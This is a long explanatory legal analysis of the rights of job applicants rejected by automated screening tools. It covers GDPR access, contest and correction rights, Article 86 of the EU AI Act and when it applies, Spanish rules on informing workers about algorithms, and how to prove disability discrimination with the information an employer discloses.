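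Participants followed the advice in only 55% of cases, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, and an earlier account from the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) described them as largely ignoring it. They tended to accept recommendations that matched their own views. But they were no less likely to follow the discriminatory system than the fair one. The study tested people making a first decision, and a reviewer with a specific complaint to investigate may be more critical. Still, the finding is a good reason to give the reviewer the complaint and the evidence for it, instead of just asking for a second look.

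Other reviewers see the error but cannot correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Its advisers had formal authority to override the result, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. A recruiter may also hesitate because reversing a rejection means admitting the employer's mistake, possibly to someone about to sue.

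The EDPS checklist recommends that organisations record every override and measure how often overrides occur. An applicant could ask how many contested rejections the employer has reversed, but the employer may not have to tell her, because the figure is not her personal data.

Even a fair review can come too late to help. The answer due on 15 May would arrive almost eleven weeks after the rejection, and by then the employer may have hired someone. The GDPR does not require it to keep the vacancy open. The applicant should therefore ask for a review as early as possible and send detailed grounds later. She could have written in her access request of 3 March: "If you rejected me automatically, I contest the decision and ask for a human review." The employer would then have had to respond by 3 April. She would not yet have known about the gap deduction, but the employer might still have been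 interviewing.

### What a successful challenge brings

If the employer removes the deduction, the applicant has 66 points and goes on to the next stage, but she is not guaranteed the job. If 200 of the 400 applicants passed the threshold and there is one vacancy, each applicant at that stage has, on average, a one in 200 chance of being hired. The reviewer may also find a different, lawful reason to reject her.

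If somebody else already has the job, Article 22(3) does not entitle the applicant to it, so she gains little from two months of letters if she wanted only that job. The employer can still correct her record, remove the score from any profile it keeps for future vacancies, and consider her for a similar post. A written admission that the deduction was wrong may also help her in a later claim.

### The debate over a right to a human decision

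Legal scholars who favour a strong right to contest see it as a form of due process, the principle that people should get a fair hearing before or after a decision that seriously affects them. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right alongside rules that require organisations to manage their systems' risks. Bayamlioğlu argues in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* that contesting is the core remedy in Article 22, and that the applicant's rights to information should be read with that purpose in mind. In its draft guidelines of April 2026, the Dutch authority similarly expects an explanation to help people check their data and challenge the decision, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

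Stewart's cases offer some support for this link between information and success. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they obtained none. The difference probably exaggerates the value of evidence. Stewart acknowledges strong selection effects, and a single researcher coded all the cases. That researcher counted a borderline case as partial access if the challenger could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with good cases are more likely to be able to do.

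Adams-Prassl doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision, because a single rule for credit, healthcare and employment is bound to be too vague for some uses and too rigid for others, and because adding a person can make decisions worse. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whom both Adams-Prassl and the EDPS cite, warn that when people and machines are combined, human bias can undermine the algorithm's consistency while the algorithm's inflexibility prevents people from using their judgement.

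This criticism applies mainly to the general ban on automated decisions. Adams-Prassl still supports letting people challenge individual decisions afterwards, and the blueprint proposes rights to an explanation, a human review and correction of the result. Dismissal is the only employment decision it would always reserve for people. Under that approach, employers could let software reject applicants as long as they offered those applicants a proper review.

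Bias in human reviewers is a serious objection to human review, particularly for disabled applicants, because human recruiters seem to penalise disability more than language models do. The Dutch authority also accepts that removing human bias can be a reason to use an algorithm. But human bias is a stronger argument against replacing the tool with a recruiter from the start than against offering a review on request. A biased reviewer may uphold the rejection, but the applicant has little to lose by asking unless she reveals a condition that the employer remembers when she next applies. The employer can reduce the risk by using fixed criteria and, as the EDPS checklist suggests, hiding sensitive data that the reviewer does not need.

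The burden on applicants is a harder objection to answer. An applicant has to suspect that software rejected her, request her data, understand the explanation and write a challenge while looking for work. People who are ill, or who find official letters difficult, are less likely to do this, even though the tool may have treated them worst. Adams-Prassl and colleagues add that an applicant who gets no interview may not realise she has been harmed. They propose letting workers' representatives bring collective complaints.

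*Opening the Black-Box in Private-Law Employment Relationships* questions whether an individual right is the best way to contest such decisions in employment. It proposes giving third parties, ideally workers' representatives, the power to negotiate, correct and overturn the tools themselves. Rejected applicants do not elect these representatives, who may therefore give applicants' interests less weight. But representatives can examine a tool for years, while an applicant usually sees only one result.

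If the gap deduction also pushed 30 other applicants below 60 and only one person complains, a successful review corrects that person's rejection and leaves the other 30 in place. Under the EDPS checklist, a frequent need for human intervention is a sign that the system is defective and should not be used until it is fixed. An employer that accepts that the deduction was wrong should therefore rescore everyone who lost points because of it, although Article 22(3) does not expressly require this.

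## What an applicant can do when a person made the final decision

Suppose a recruiter had opened the application of the woman who scored 58, spent ten minutes on her CV with the score beside it, and decided not to invite her. If the recruiter had the authority and the information to decide otherwise, Article 22 GDPR does not cover the rejection. The employer does not need any of the three exceptions, and the applicant has no right under Article 22(3) to have the decision reviewed. The strict rule on automated decisions based on health data does not apply either, though the employer still needs an exception under Article 9 to use such data.

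It is less clear whether she also loses the right to an explanation. Authorities have disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions outside Article 22. Recital 63 supports the applicant, since it describes a right to know the logic involved in "any automatic personal data processing". But it isn't binding, and the 2025 judgment that confirmed the right to an explanation concerned a solely automated decision. She should still ask for an explanation, though she may not get one.

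An applicant has a right to a copy of her data whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. If the tool adds up fixed points, her record may list each part of the score, which tells her most of what an explanation would. If a language model produced the score, the record may hold only the number and a few generated sentences, so the lack of an explanation matters much more. The recruiter's notes then become the most valuable item, since they may contain the actual reasons. If the access log shows that the recruiter had the application open for only six seconds, the applicant has good reason to argue again that Article 22 applies.

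### Correcting a score or an opinion

The easiest errors to correct under Article 16 are factual ones, such as employment dates that the parser misread. The Working Party's guidelines on profiling extend the right to the tool's output, so an applicant can also ask the employer to correct or delete a score calculated from the wrong dates. Under Article 18(1)(a), she can have the employer restrict its use of the data while it checks their accuracy, and under Article 19 the employer normally has to pass the correction on to the vendor.

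A score calculated from correct data is harder to call inaccurate. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice judged accuracy by the purpose of the data. An exam script is meant to record what a candidate knew on the day, so the candidate cannot correct wrong answers afterwards. The Court's examples of inaccuracy were two candidates' scripts being mixed up, pages going missing, and comments that do not record what the examiner thought. Similar errors could occur in hiring if the tool scored another applicant's interview transcript, the parser dropped the second page of a CV, or the dashboard showed 58 when the tool had calculated 68.

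Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, takes a similar approach to AI. Santos (2026), in *La AEPD vincula la exactitud del RGPD a la finalidad del tratamiento*, reports that the authority's technical note of 21 July ties accuracy to the purpose of the processing, not to absolute truth. An employer might say that the score's purpose is to record the tool's output, so 58 is accurate if the tool produced it. The applicant can answer that the employer uses the score to judge who suits the job, and that a number which changes from one run to the next is not accurate enough for that. Her argument is better, because employers screen applicants to find people who suit the job.

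It won't help her against every bad prediction, though. The Working Party's guidelines describe a patient whom a surgery's computer places in a group likely to develop heart disease. Even if the patient never develops it, the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it gave only a likelihood. A prediction that an applicant would perform below average is at least as hard to refute, since the employer didn't hire her and nobody will find out how she would have performed.

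An applicant has a strong case for correction if the data or the calculation was wrong, but a weak one if she only thinks that a career gap should not count. The same distinction applies to recruiters' comments. "Left her last job after a dispute" is a factual claim that she can have corrected if it is false, but "seemed unmotivated" accurately records an opinion. If the employer refuses a correction, she can ask it to add a short statement to her record. A correction or statement will seldom change a past rejection, but it could help if the employer keeps her profile for future vacancies.

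### Objecting to being scored

If the employer's legal basis for processing an applicant's data is legitimate interests or a public task, she can object under Article 21 for reasons specific to her situation. The employer must then stop processing the data unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

An objection cannot undo a rejection, but it is more useful against what the employer or vendor does next, such as keeping the applicant's profile, training a new model on her CV, or scoring her next application. When she reapplies, she could write before screening starts that the tool is likely to misjudge a long interruption in her career, and ask for a recruiter to assess her without a score. The employer would then have to show a compelling reason why it must score this particular applicant, and saving three minutes of a recruiter's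 time would not be enough.

A disabled applicant's particular situation may be her disability, in which case she has to disclose more about it to make her objection more persuasive. As when asking for accommodations, she can describe the disability's effect without giving the diagnosis.

### Fairness and accuracy

Article 5 GDPR applies to every use of personal data, including a score that a recruiter only glanced at. The employer must process the data fairly and transparently, use no more than it needs, and take every reasonable step to keep the data accurate. It must also be able to demonstrate that it meets these requirements.

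The GDPR does not define fairness, but recital 71 links it to preventing discriminatory effects, including those based on health. Under the EDPB's guidelines on data protection by design, organisations should regularly check whether their algorithms work as intended and correct any bias they find. An applicant can therefore ask whether the employer has checked that identical CVs get similar scores, and whether it considered how the gap deduction affects people who have been ill. Article 5 gives her no separate right to an answer, but an employer that has none will find it hard to show that it complied.

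A supervisory authority can act on such duties before anyone has been rejected. In September 2026, the AEPD sent a warning to a company that was considering an AI tool for screening and assessing CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis*, 2026). *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority told the company the tool needed risk checks and real human review before it went live. Adding a recruiter to the process did not remove the need to examine the tool.

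### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for decisions in which a person took part. It gives an affected person a right to an explanation from the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. In hiring, this is normally the employer.

The tool has to be a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. That includes tools that predict how well an applicant would perform, but probably not plain yes-or-no filters. There may be disputes about tools in between, and the Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026) of the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

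The employer must also have taken its decision "on the basis of" the system's output. This can be true even if the recruiter considered the score and then made up her own mind. However, recital 171 describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, so an employer could cite it to argue that the score was one factor among several. The applicant has the stronger position because the binding article does not contain the word "mainly", but she would still lose if the recruiter never looked at the score.

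The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, as under Article 22 GDPR. The applicant must also consider that it had an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording refers to what she considers, she should not have to prove discrimination to find out whether it happened. It would be sensible to name the right concerned, such as non-discrimination.

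If these conditions are met, the employer owes her clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It might be enough to tell her that the tool gave her 58 points after deducting eight for a career gap, that the recruiter saw this score before reading her CV, and that the recruiter rejected her mainly because she had not managed a team. This explanation includes the recruiter's reasons, which an explanation of the tool's logic would leave out. Article 86 may give her less information about the tool itself than the GDPR would. An employer could try to describe the system's "role" in one sentence ("the score was one of three factors"), whereas the GDPR explanation has to cover the procedure and principles that the tool actually applied to her data.

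| | Article 15 GDPR | Article 22 GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any use of her personal data | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, with such effects and an adverse impact as she sees it |
| If a recruiter took a meaningful part | Applies, but the duty to explain the logic is disputed | Does not apply | Applies |
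| What she gets | A copy of her data, information about their use, and the logic of Article 22 decisions | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a right to contest | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Simple yes-or-no filter | Covered | Arguably covered | Probably not covered |
| Time limit for the employer | One month, extendable by two | The same | None in the article |
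| Available for hiring tools | Yes | Yes | Probably not before 2 December 2027 |

### Whether Article 86 is the easier route

Grozdanovski, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025, argues that Article 86 may be more accessible than Article 22 GDPR for applicants who suspect discrimination, because of the information it offers and because its conditions are easier to meet. Grozdanovski reasons that a claimant normally has to tell a court how one event caused another, but an applicant disadvantaged by an opaque system often cannot know this. Before a trial, she may need information such as the logic behind the output and the recruiter's reasons for relying on it.

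The argument about the recruiter is convincing. Under Article 22, an applicant has to show that human involvement was not meaningful, usually with records that only the employer holds. Under Article 86, she can avoid that dispute and ask for the recruiter's reasons directly. Grozdanovski also acknowledges that neither provision guarantees disclosure. To use Article 86, she still has to show that the tool was high-risk and that the decision relied on it, and the employer holds the evidence on both points. Article 86 also sets no deadline for the employer's answer, which is a drawback where, as in Germany, she has two months to claim compensation.

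Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. If software alone rejected the applicant, the GDPR entitles her to an explanation, so Article 86 adds little. If a recruiter decided, Article 86 should still apply, even if the employer argues that Article 15 of the GDPR already gives the applicant her data, because a copy of a score does not explain what part the score played in the decision. The phrase "to the extent" also suggests that Article 86 can fill whatever gap the GDPR leaves.

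Since the SCHUFA judgment, a score on which someone else "draws strongly" can itself be an automated decision, with a right to an explanation under the GDPR. If courts also limited Article 86 to decisions based "mainly" on the output, most of the cases it covered might already fall under the GDPR. Article 86 would add only those in which the score was the main basis for the decision but was not drawn on strongly enough for the GDPR to apply. Reading "on the basis of" in its ordinary sense avoids this and gives the article a purpose of its own.

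### Whether Article 86 applies before December 2027

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk hiring systems does not mention it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moves only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended Article 113, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the date for everything without a special rule. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* also notes that the amendment does not change the dates of duties it doesn't address.

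Article 86 is hard to use because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, and that section does not yet apply to hiring tools. An employer can argue that no hiring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant can reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that this list is already published.

Article 111(2), on systems already in use, is harder for her to answer. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date for Chapter III, 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Operators include deployers, such as the employer. Any tool that an employer is using in December 2026 is already in service, and no change that would bring it under the Act can have happened yet. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts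 every employer from Article 86 until 2 December 2027.

An applicant probably cannot enforce Article 86 against an employer before 2 December 2027. The exemption in Article 111(2) refers to "this Regulation" as a whole and excludes only the Act's prohibited practices. She could argue that the exemption is about designing and certifying products, because Recital 39 of the amending regulation refers to giving providers sufficient time, and an employer can explain a decision without redesigning anything. She could also argue that the reference to "the date" is unclear because Chapter III has several starting dates, but Recital 39 refers to the date on which the "relevant provisions" apply, which for hiring tools points to December 2027. She can still mention Article 86 in her access request, as long as she does not rely on it alone.

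The exemption continues after that date. If an employer puts a tool into service in 2026 and the vendor never changes its design significantly, applicants in 2029 may still have no right under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For private employers, much depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model that produces the scores would plausibly count, while a new colour scheme would not. Few hiring tools are likely to stay unchanged for years, but an applicant would need the version history to prove that the tool used on her had changed.

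### Spain's rules on telling workers about algorithms

Some countries give workers' representatives a right to information about algorithms, which they can use before any applicant is rejected. Spain did this through a decree published in its official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021). Article 64.4 of the Workers' Statute now entitles works councils to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect certain decisions, including those on access to employment. The Spanish labour ministry confirms in *Consulta pública previa sobre el anteproyecto de ley* (2026) that the rule applies to every company that uses such tools.

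A works council could therefore learn that a screening tool deducts eight points for a two-year gap, and press the employer to remove the deduction for everyone. *La regulación laboral de la gestión algorítmica* (2026), from the trade union confederation CCOO, argues that the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment on explanations and a Spanish Supreme Court ruling (1119/2025) strengthen the position of workers' representatives. The European judgment concerned an individual's right to an explanation about herself, so it applies to a works council only by analogy.

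Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026, added a duty to inform each worker individually. Rijo explains that employers must disclose in writing that they use automated decision-making systems. If the systems help decide matters such as hours, pay, promotion or dismissal, employers must also explain the criteria and operating rules. New workers get this information before they start, and existing workers can ask for it and should get an answer within 30 working days. The ministry's March draft, *Real Decreto por el que se transpone la Directiva (UE) 2019/1152* (2026), would have required employers to disclose only that such systems existed and which working conditions they affected.

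The algorithm clause may face a legal challenge. El Derecho's *Nuevas obligaciones de información laboral* (2026) points out that the Workers' Statute lets a decree set only the "terms and time limits" of the information, and treats this clause as the clearest example of a rule that may go beyond that power.

Rejected applicants get almost nothing from the decree, because it covers employment relationships, generally those lasting more than four weeks. They will not learn how software ranked them, even though the person who gets the job will learn how software sets her shifts. However, an employee who applies for a promotion with her current employer can ask how the system that assessed her works, because she is already a worker.

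The works council's right is more relevant to outside applicants, but it helps them only indirectly. The council receives general rules, not individual results, and the employer can require it to keep some information confidential. Small companies often have no elected representatives. An applicant who suspects that a tool penalises employment gaps could still write to the council or a union and describe what happened. Even if they cannot tell her anything, they can ask the employer about the rule.

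EU law protects applicants better in one sector, platform work. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires digital labour platforms to inform people about the automated systems used in recruiting them. From the start of recruitment, it also forbids platforms to process personal data to infer someone's disability or state of health. Spain's labour ministry was still consulting on its implementing law in August 2026. The directive does not help someone who applies for an ordinary office job.

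## Proving disability discrimination with the disclosed information

By mid-April, the applicant who scored 58 knows that the tool deducted eight points for the gap in her CV, and that she would have passed without the deduction. Equality law determines whether the employer could lawfully penalise the gap, and the answer is the same whether software or a recruiter rejected her. The main rules on disability are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), usually called the Employment Equality Directive. It applies to selection criteria in private companies and public bodies, so it covers a screening tool's deductions and thresholds. In court, she would normally rely on the national law that implements the directive, which may give her more protection than the directive but not less.

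### Who counts as disabled

The directive does not define disability, so the Court of Justice of the European Union has had to. Its current definition comes from *Ring and Skouboe Werge* (2013), often called *HK Danmark* after the trade union that brought the cases. Danish law let employers give only one month's notice when dismissing anyone who had been on paid sick leave for 120 days in the past year. The union argued that two women who had lost their jobs this way had been absent because of disabilities.

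Under the Court's definition, a person is disabled if a physical, mental or psychological impairment causes her a long-term limitation that, combined with various barriers, may hinder her from participating in working life on an equal basis with others. An illness can cause such a limitation whether or not it is curable. A person can be disabled and still be able to work.

The applicant's two years of treatment suggest a long-term condition, but they don't prove that she was disabled on 1 March. If she had fully recovered by then, the employer could argue that she no longer had any limitation. The directive does not mention past disabilities, although some national laws do, including Ireland's. If the illness instead left her with lasting fatigue that makes long shifts difficult, she would have a good case for meeting the definition. She has to prove this herself, probably with medical evidence,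 because under recital 31 the employer does not have to prove anything about her disability.

Someone who is not disabled can also have a claim. In the *Bervidi* judgment of 2025, the Court extended the ban on indirect discrimination to an employee who was caring for a disabled child. A commentary on Mondaq warns employers to be careful with criteria such as flexibility, availability and working hours. An applicant who took two years off to care for a disabled child could make a similar argument if an algorithm lowered their score because of the gap.

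### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a disability. If a language model gives a CV a lower score because it mentions a scholarship for disabled students, that is direct discrimination, even if nobody at the company intended it. The employer has few defences, and the main one is that the job genuinely requires a characteristic the applicant lacks and the requirement is proportionate. The directive also treats an instruction to discriminate as discrimination, which could cover what an employer tells its vendor to filter out.

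A penalty for career gaps is more likely to be *indirect* discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people with a particular disability at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. The closest parallel is the Danish rule, which applied equally to everyone who had been ill for 120 days, so the Court did not consider it direct discrimination. But disabled workers were more likely to reach 120 days, because they can fall ill because of their disability as well as for the same reasons as anybody else. Disabled applicants likewise have an additional reason for a career gap.

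The Court reached this conclusion by reasoning about disability and did not need statistics, which helps an applicant who has none. However, the Danish rule counted only sick leave, whereas people also have career gaps because they studied, raised children or could not find work. A court might therefore want some evidence that disabled people have more gaps than others.

Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that only the effect of a practice matters for indirect discrimination, so the applicant does not have to show that the employer meant to disadvantage disabled people.

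### How an employer could justify the gap penalty

A neutral rule that disadvantages disabled people is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The employer might say that it deducts points for employment gaps because skills go out of date. Hiring people with current skills is a legitimate aim, but the deduction is appropriate only if a gap is a reasonable sign of outdated skills in that job. Without published research on how people with gaps perform, the employer would need its own evidence.

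The employer would also have to show that the deduction was necessary, which is difficult if a short test of current knowledge would serve the same purpose. If the tool deducts the same eight points for any gap longer than a year, it treats 13 months away like five years. That is hard to explain if the aim is to find outdated skills.

Another possible aim is to avoid hiring people who will often be absent. In *Ruiz Conejero* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Spanish law that allowed employers to dismiss people for repeated absences, even justified ones. The Court accepted that combating absenteeism was a legitimate aim, and left the Spanish court to decide whether the law went further than necessary. An employer that uses a gap to predict absences is in a weaker position, because it penalises the applicant for absences that have not happened. In the Danish case,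 the Court also took account of member states' discretion in social policy, which a company that chooses its own scoring rules cannot claim.

The employer could more easily defend giving her fewer points for experience. In *Cadman*, a 2006 case about equal pay, the Court accepted that using length of service is normally an appropriate way to reward experience that helps people do their jobs better. An applicant who lost points under both headings should therefore challenge the eight-point deduction first.

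The directive contains a second defence that applies only to disability. A neutral rule is not indirect discrimination if national law requires the employer to take appropriate measures to remove the disadvantage. The Court of Justice of the European Union showed the limits of this defence in *Nobel Plastiques Iberica* (2019). A worker who assembled plastic pipes had an elbow condition and had repeatedly asked her employer to adapt her work. The company then chose whom to dismiss using criteria that included productivity below 95% and a high absence rate. Her productivity was 59.82% and her absence rate 69.55%. According to the labour inspectorate, the company had not adapted her workplace to her condition.

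*Dismissal of Disabled Employee not Discriminatory if Reasonable Accommodation Is Provided* (2020) indicates that the Court found such criteria discriminatory unless the employer has first provided reasonable accommodation. An employer therefore cannot defend itself merely by citing a duty to accommodate that it did not fulfil.

In hiring, an employer could reply that the applicant never asked it to disregard the gap. She could reasonably answer that she could not ask for an exception to a rule she did not know existed. The Court has not decided this point for a screening tool, but an employer that keeps its scoring rules secret should not benefit when applicants fail to object to them.

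### Accommodation during recruitment

Article 5 of the directive requires employers to take appropriate measures, "where needed in a particular case", to give a disabled person access to employment. Buyl and colleagues point out that this duty covers the entire hiring process and that breaching it is itself discrimination. In screening, an accommodation could be extra time on a test, written questions instead of a video interview, or a recruiter who assesses the application without the tool.

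The employer can refuse a measure that would impose a disproportionate burden, given its cost, the employer's size and resources, and any public funding. Giving one person 25 minutes instead of 20 for an online test costs almost nothing, so even a small employer would struggle to justify refusing. If the vendor's software does not allow extra time, the employer should look for another way to test the same skill. The employer does not have to hire someone who could not perform the essential functions of the job even with accommodation.

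The employer's knowledge also matters because accommodation is required "where needed in a particular case". A company can reconsider a gap penalty for everyone without knowing about anyone's health, but it cannot give a particular applicant extra time if it has no reason to think she needs it. An applicant who takes a timed test without mentioning her disability therefore has a weak claim that the employer failed to accommodate her, though she could still argue that the time limit is indirect discrimination.

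A disabled applicant may not have to formally request an accommodation. According to a law-firm commentary on JD Supra, *HK Danmark* suggests that employers may have to explore an accommodation that the employee has not specifically requested. That case concerned existing employees, whose difficulties an employer can see. An employer knows much less about an applicant who has only filled in an online form, but if she writes "I use a screen reader" on it, the employer should at least ask whether she can take the test.

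If she told the personnel department but the recruiter never saw the email, the employer is probably still responsible, because the duty falls on the company and she cannot control its internal communication. If she told only the vendor, she can argue that it was collecting applications on the employer's behalf, but it is safer to inform both the employer and the vendor.

Buyl and colleagues note that disclosing a disability requires trust and that employers often don't know their legal options for offering accommodation. An employer can reduce both problems by asking every applicant before a test whether they need an adjustment and keeping the answers away from the scoring tool.

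### When the employer has to prove its case

Normally, the person who brings a claim has to prove it. Under Article 10 of the directive, however, an applicant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. Member states don't have to apply this rule in proceedings where the court itself investigates the facts.

Mealha (2026), a legal secretary at the EU's General Court, lists in *Proving discrimination* what an applicant needs for the first stage: a protected characteristic, less favourable treatment or effects, and an apparent causal link between them. For a gap penalty, the applicant would need medical evidence of her disability, the employer's explanation of the deduction, and some reason to think that such deductions affect disabled people more.

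The Court has not said exactly how strong this evidence must be. In a 2012 opinion cited in *The Distribution of the Burden of Proof in EU Antidiscrimination Law* (Kogovšek Šalamon, 2026), Advocate General Juliane Kokott, one of the Court's independent legal advisers, warned that demanding a high degree of certainty would make the rule practically redundant. An applicant who could already prove discrimination would not need the rule.

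The 1989 case *Danfoss* suggests how the rule could work with an opaque tool. Women at a Danish company earned 6.85% less than men on average, but the pay system was so unclear that they could not tell which part of their pay caused the difference. The Court held that the employer had to show how it had applied its criteria, which would force it to make the system transparent. The situation looks similar when a screening tool passes noticeably fewer disabled applicants for reasons nobody can identify. However, *Danfoss* concerned equal pay, and the women could show the difference in average pay, while a rejected applicant usually cannot show that the tool passes fewer disabled people.

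If the burden of proof shifts to an employer that cannot explain the tool, the employer is at a disadvantage, because it cannot prove that a score had nothing to do with disability without knowing what the score was based on.

### What Kelly and Meister asked for

Two rejected applicants tried to use equality law to see how they compared with their competitors. In March 2002, University College Dublin rejected Patrick Kelly, a teacher in Dublin, for a master's course in social work. He complained of sex discrimination because he believed he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman offered a place. To prove this, he asked for the other candidates' applications and scoring sheets.

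In *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the burden-of-proof rules did not entitle Kelly to the information he sought. The Court accepted that refusing disclosure could undermine the purpose of those rules, and left the Irish court to decide whether it had. It also noted that the university had offered him part of what he wanted. In May 2012 the Irish High Court found the ruling unfavourable to Kelly, according to the Irish Times' *ECJ ruled against applicant in 10-year-old case*.

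Galina Meister received even less information. She was born in Russia in 1961 and had an engineering degree that Germany recognised. A company called Speech Design advertised twice for an experienced software developer and rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person the company had hired.

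The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) held that Meister, a rejected applicant, had no right to know whether the company had hired anyone. However, a court could treat the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. It could also consider that the company did not dispute her expertise but had not invited her to an interview.

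Meister still lost her case. According to the National Law Review, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the employer's refusal alone did not establish a presumption of discrimination. An employer's silence is therefore best used to support other evidence.

In 2023, the same court was more generous to a severely disabled applicant, who alleged that the employer had not told its works council about the application, although German law requires this. The court took into account that the applicant could not see what went on inside the company, and held that the allegation was enough for a presumption of discrimination. Severely disabled applicants in Germany should therefore find out whether the employer followed this procedure.

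### What GDPR access adds

Grozdanovski argues that equality law assumes people can notice when someone treats them worse than others. This was already difficult for Kelly and Meister. An applicant assessed by a screening tool might not even know whom to compare herself with, because she does not know which detail of her CV affected the result.

The GDPR solves part of this problem. It lets an applicant obtain her own scores, the recruiters' notes about her and, if the decision was solely automated, an explanation of the result. Meister could have checked a copy of her file to see whether anyone had written down a reason for rejecting her.

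An employer that ignores an access request withholds information that it has a legal duty to provide. A court could reasonably draw a stronger conclusion from this than from Speech Design's refusal, because equality law did not require Speech Design to disclose the information it withheld. However, the court might also decide that the employer was merely disorganised.

Each item in the reply can support a different claim:

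| What the employer discloses | Claim it supports | What the applicant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| An eight-point deduction for a gap | Indirect discrimination | A reason to think that disabled people have more gaps |
| A low score on a timed test, with response times | Indirect discrimination through the time limit, or failure to accommodate | Evidence that the disability slowed her down |
| An email asking for extra time, with no reply | Failure to accommodate | Evidence that she needed the extra time and that it would have been a reasonable measure |
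| A session log that ends at a button her screen reader could not find | Indirect discrimination, or failure to accommodate if she reported the problem | Evidence that the form, and not her connection, caused the failure |
| A note or generated comment about her health | Direct discrimination | A link between the comment and the rejection |
| An incomplete reply, or none | Supporting evidence for any of these claims | At least one other fact that suggests discrimination |

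The *gap deduction* is the clearest item because the employer has admitted the rule and its effect on her. The parties would still dispute whether the rule disadvantages disabled people generally and whether the employer can justify it.

*Timed-test data* can help show whether a time limit caused an applicant to fail. Suppose a test has 30 questions, a limit of 20 minutes and a pass mark of 18. An applicant with a visual impairment answers only 18 questions before time runs out, but gets 17 right. At the same speed and accuracy, she would have answered 22 or 23 questions in 25 minutes and got about 21 right. This is an estimate, since later questions may be harder, but it suggests that she failed because of the time limit. If the job requires people to work quickly, the employer may be able to justify the limit. For most office jobs, it would have to explain why five extra minutes matter.

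An ignored request for accommodation may be the strongest evidence, because the applicant doesn't have to compare herself with others. Her email asking for extra time shows that the employer knew about the need, and the test settings show that it did nothing. The employer could still argue that she failed for another reason. If she answered every question and got half of them wrong, extra time might not have helped, although she may have rushed.

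A comment about an applicant's health is good evidence of discrimination if a recruiter wrote it before deciding. If a language model wrote it, the comment may not describe what affected the score. The comment would still help to establish a presumption of discrimination, and the employer would then have to show that the model would have given the same score without the health information.

### An example with 1,000 applicants

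Access does not give an applicant the figures for other applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer whose tool penalises long gaps in a CV. Ten of the 100 applicants with long gaps pass, as do 270 of the 900 without. Eighty of the 1,000 applicants are disabled, and 40 of those have long gaps. Suppose also that disability affects the score only through the gaps.

Of the 80 disabled applicants, 4 of the 40 with gaps (10%) and 12 of the 40 without gaps (30%) would then pass, for a total of 16, or 20%. At the same rates, 6 of the 60 other applicants with gaps and 258 of the 860 without gaps would pass, for a total of 264 out of 920, or 28.7%.

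| Group | Applicants | With long gaps | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Disabled | 80 | 40 | 16 | 20.0% |
| Not disabled | 920 | 60 | 264 | 28.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 280 | 28.0% |

The tool has no information about who is disabled and treats all employment gaps alike. Disabled applicants are still about 30% less likely to pass, because half of them have long gaps, compared with 6.5% of other applicants.

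Indirect discrimination depends on how likely each group is to suffer the disadvantage, so the employer would not answer the claim by pointing out that 60 of the 100 people with gaps are not disabled. The employer could also object that a difference of 8.7 percentage points is too small to matter. Kogovšek Šalamon explains that EU law sets no numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage", and that a detailed statistical analysis may not always be necessary. National courts would decide whether this difference is enough.

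The employer's best objection is that the difference could be due to chance. With only 80 disabled applicants, a tool that treated both groups equally would still produce a difference at least this large in about one of every ten hiring rounds of this size. According to Mealha, the Court expects statistics to reflect more than chance or a short-term effect, but has also accepted that a smaller difference can matter if it persists. If the same rates appeared across four such rounds, the probability of chance producing a difference at least this large would fall to about one in 1,000.

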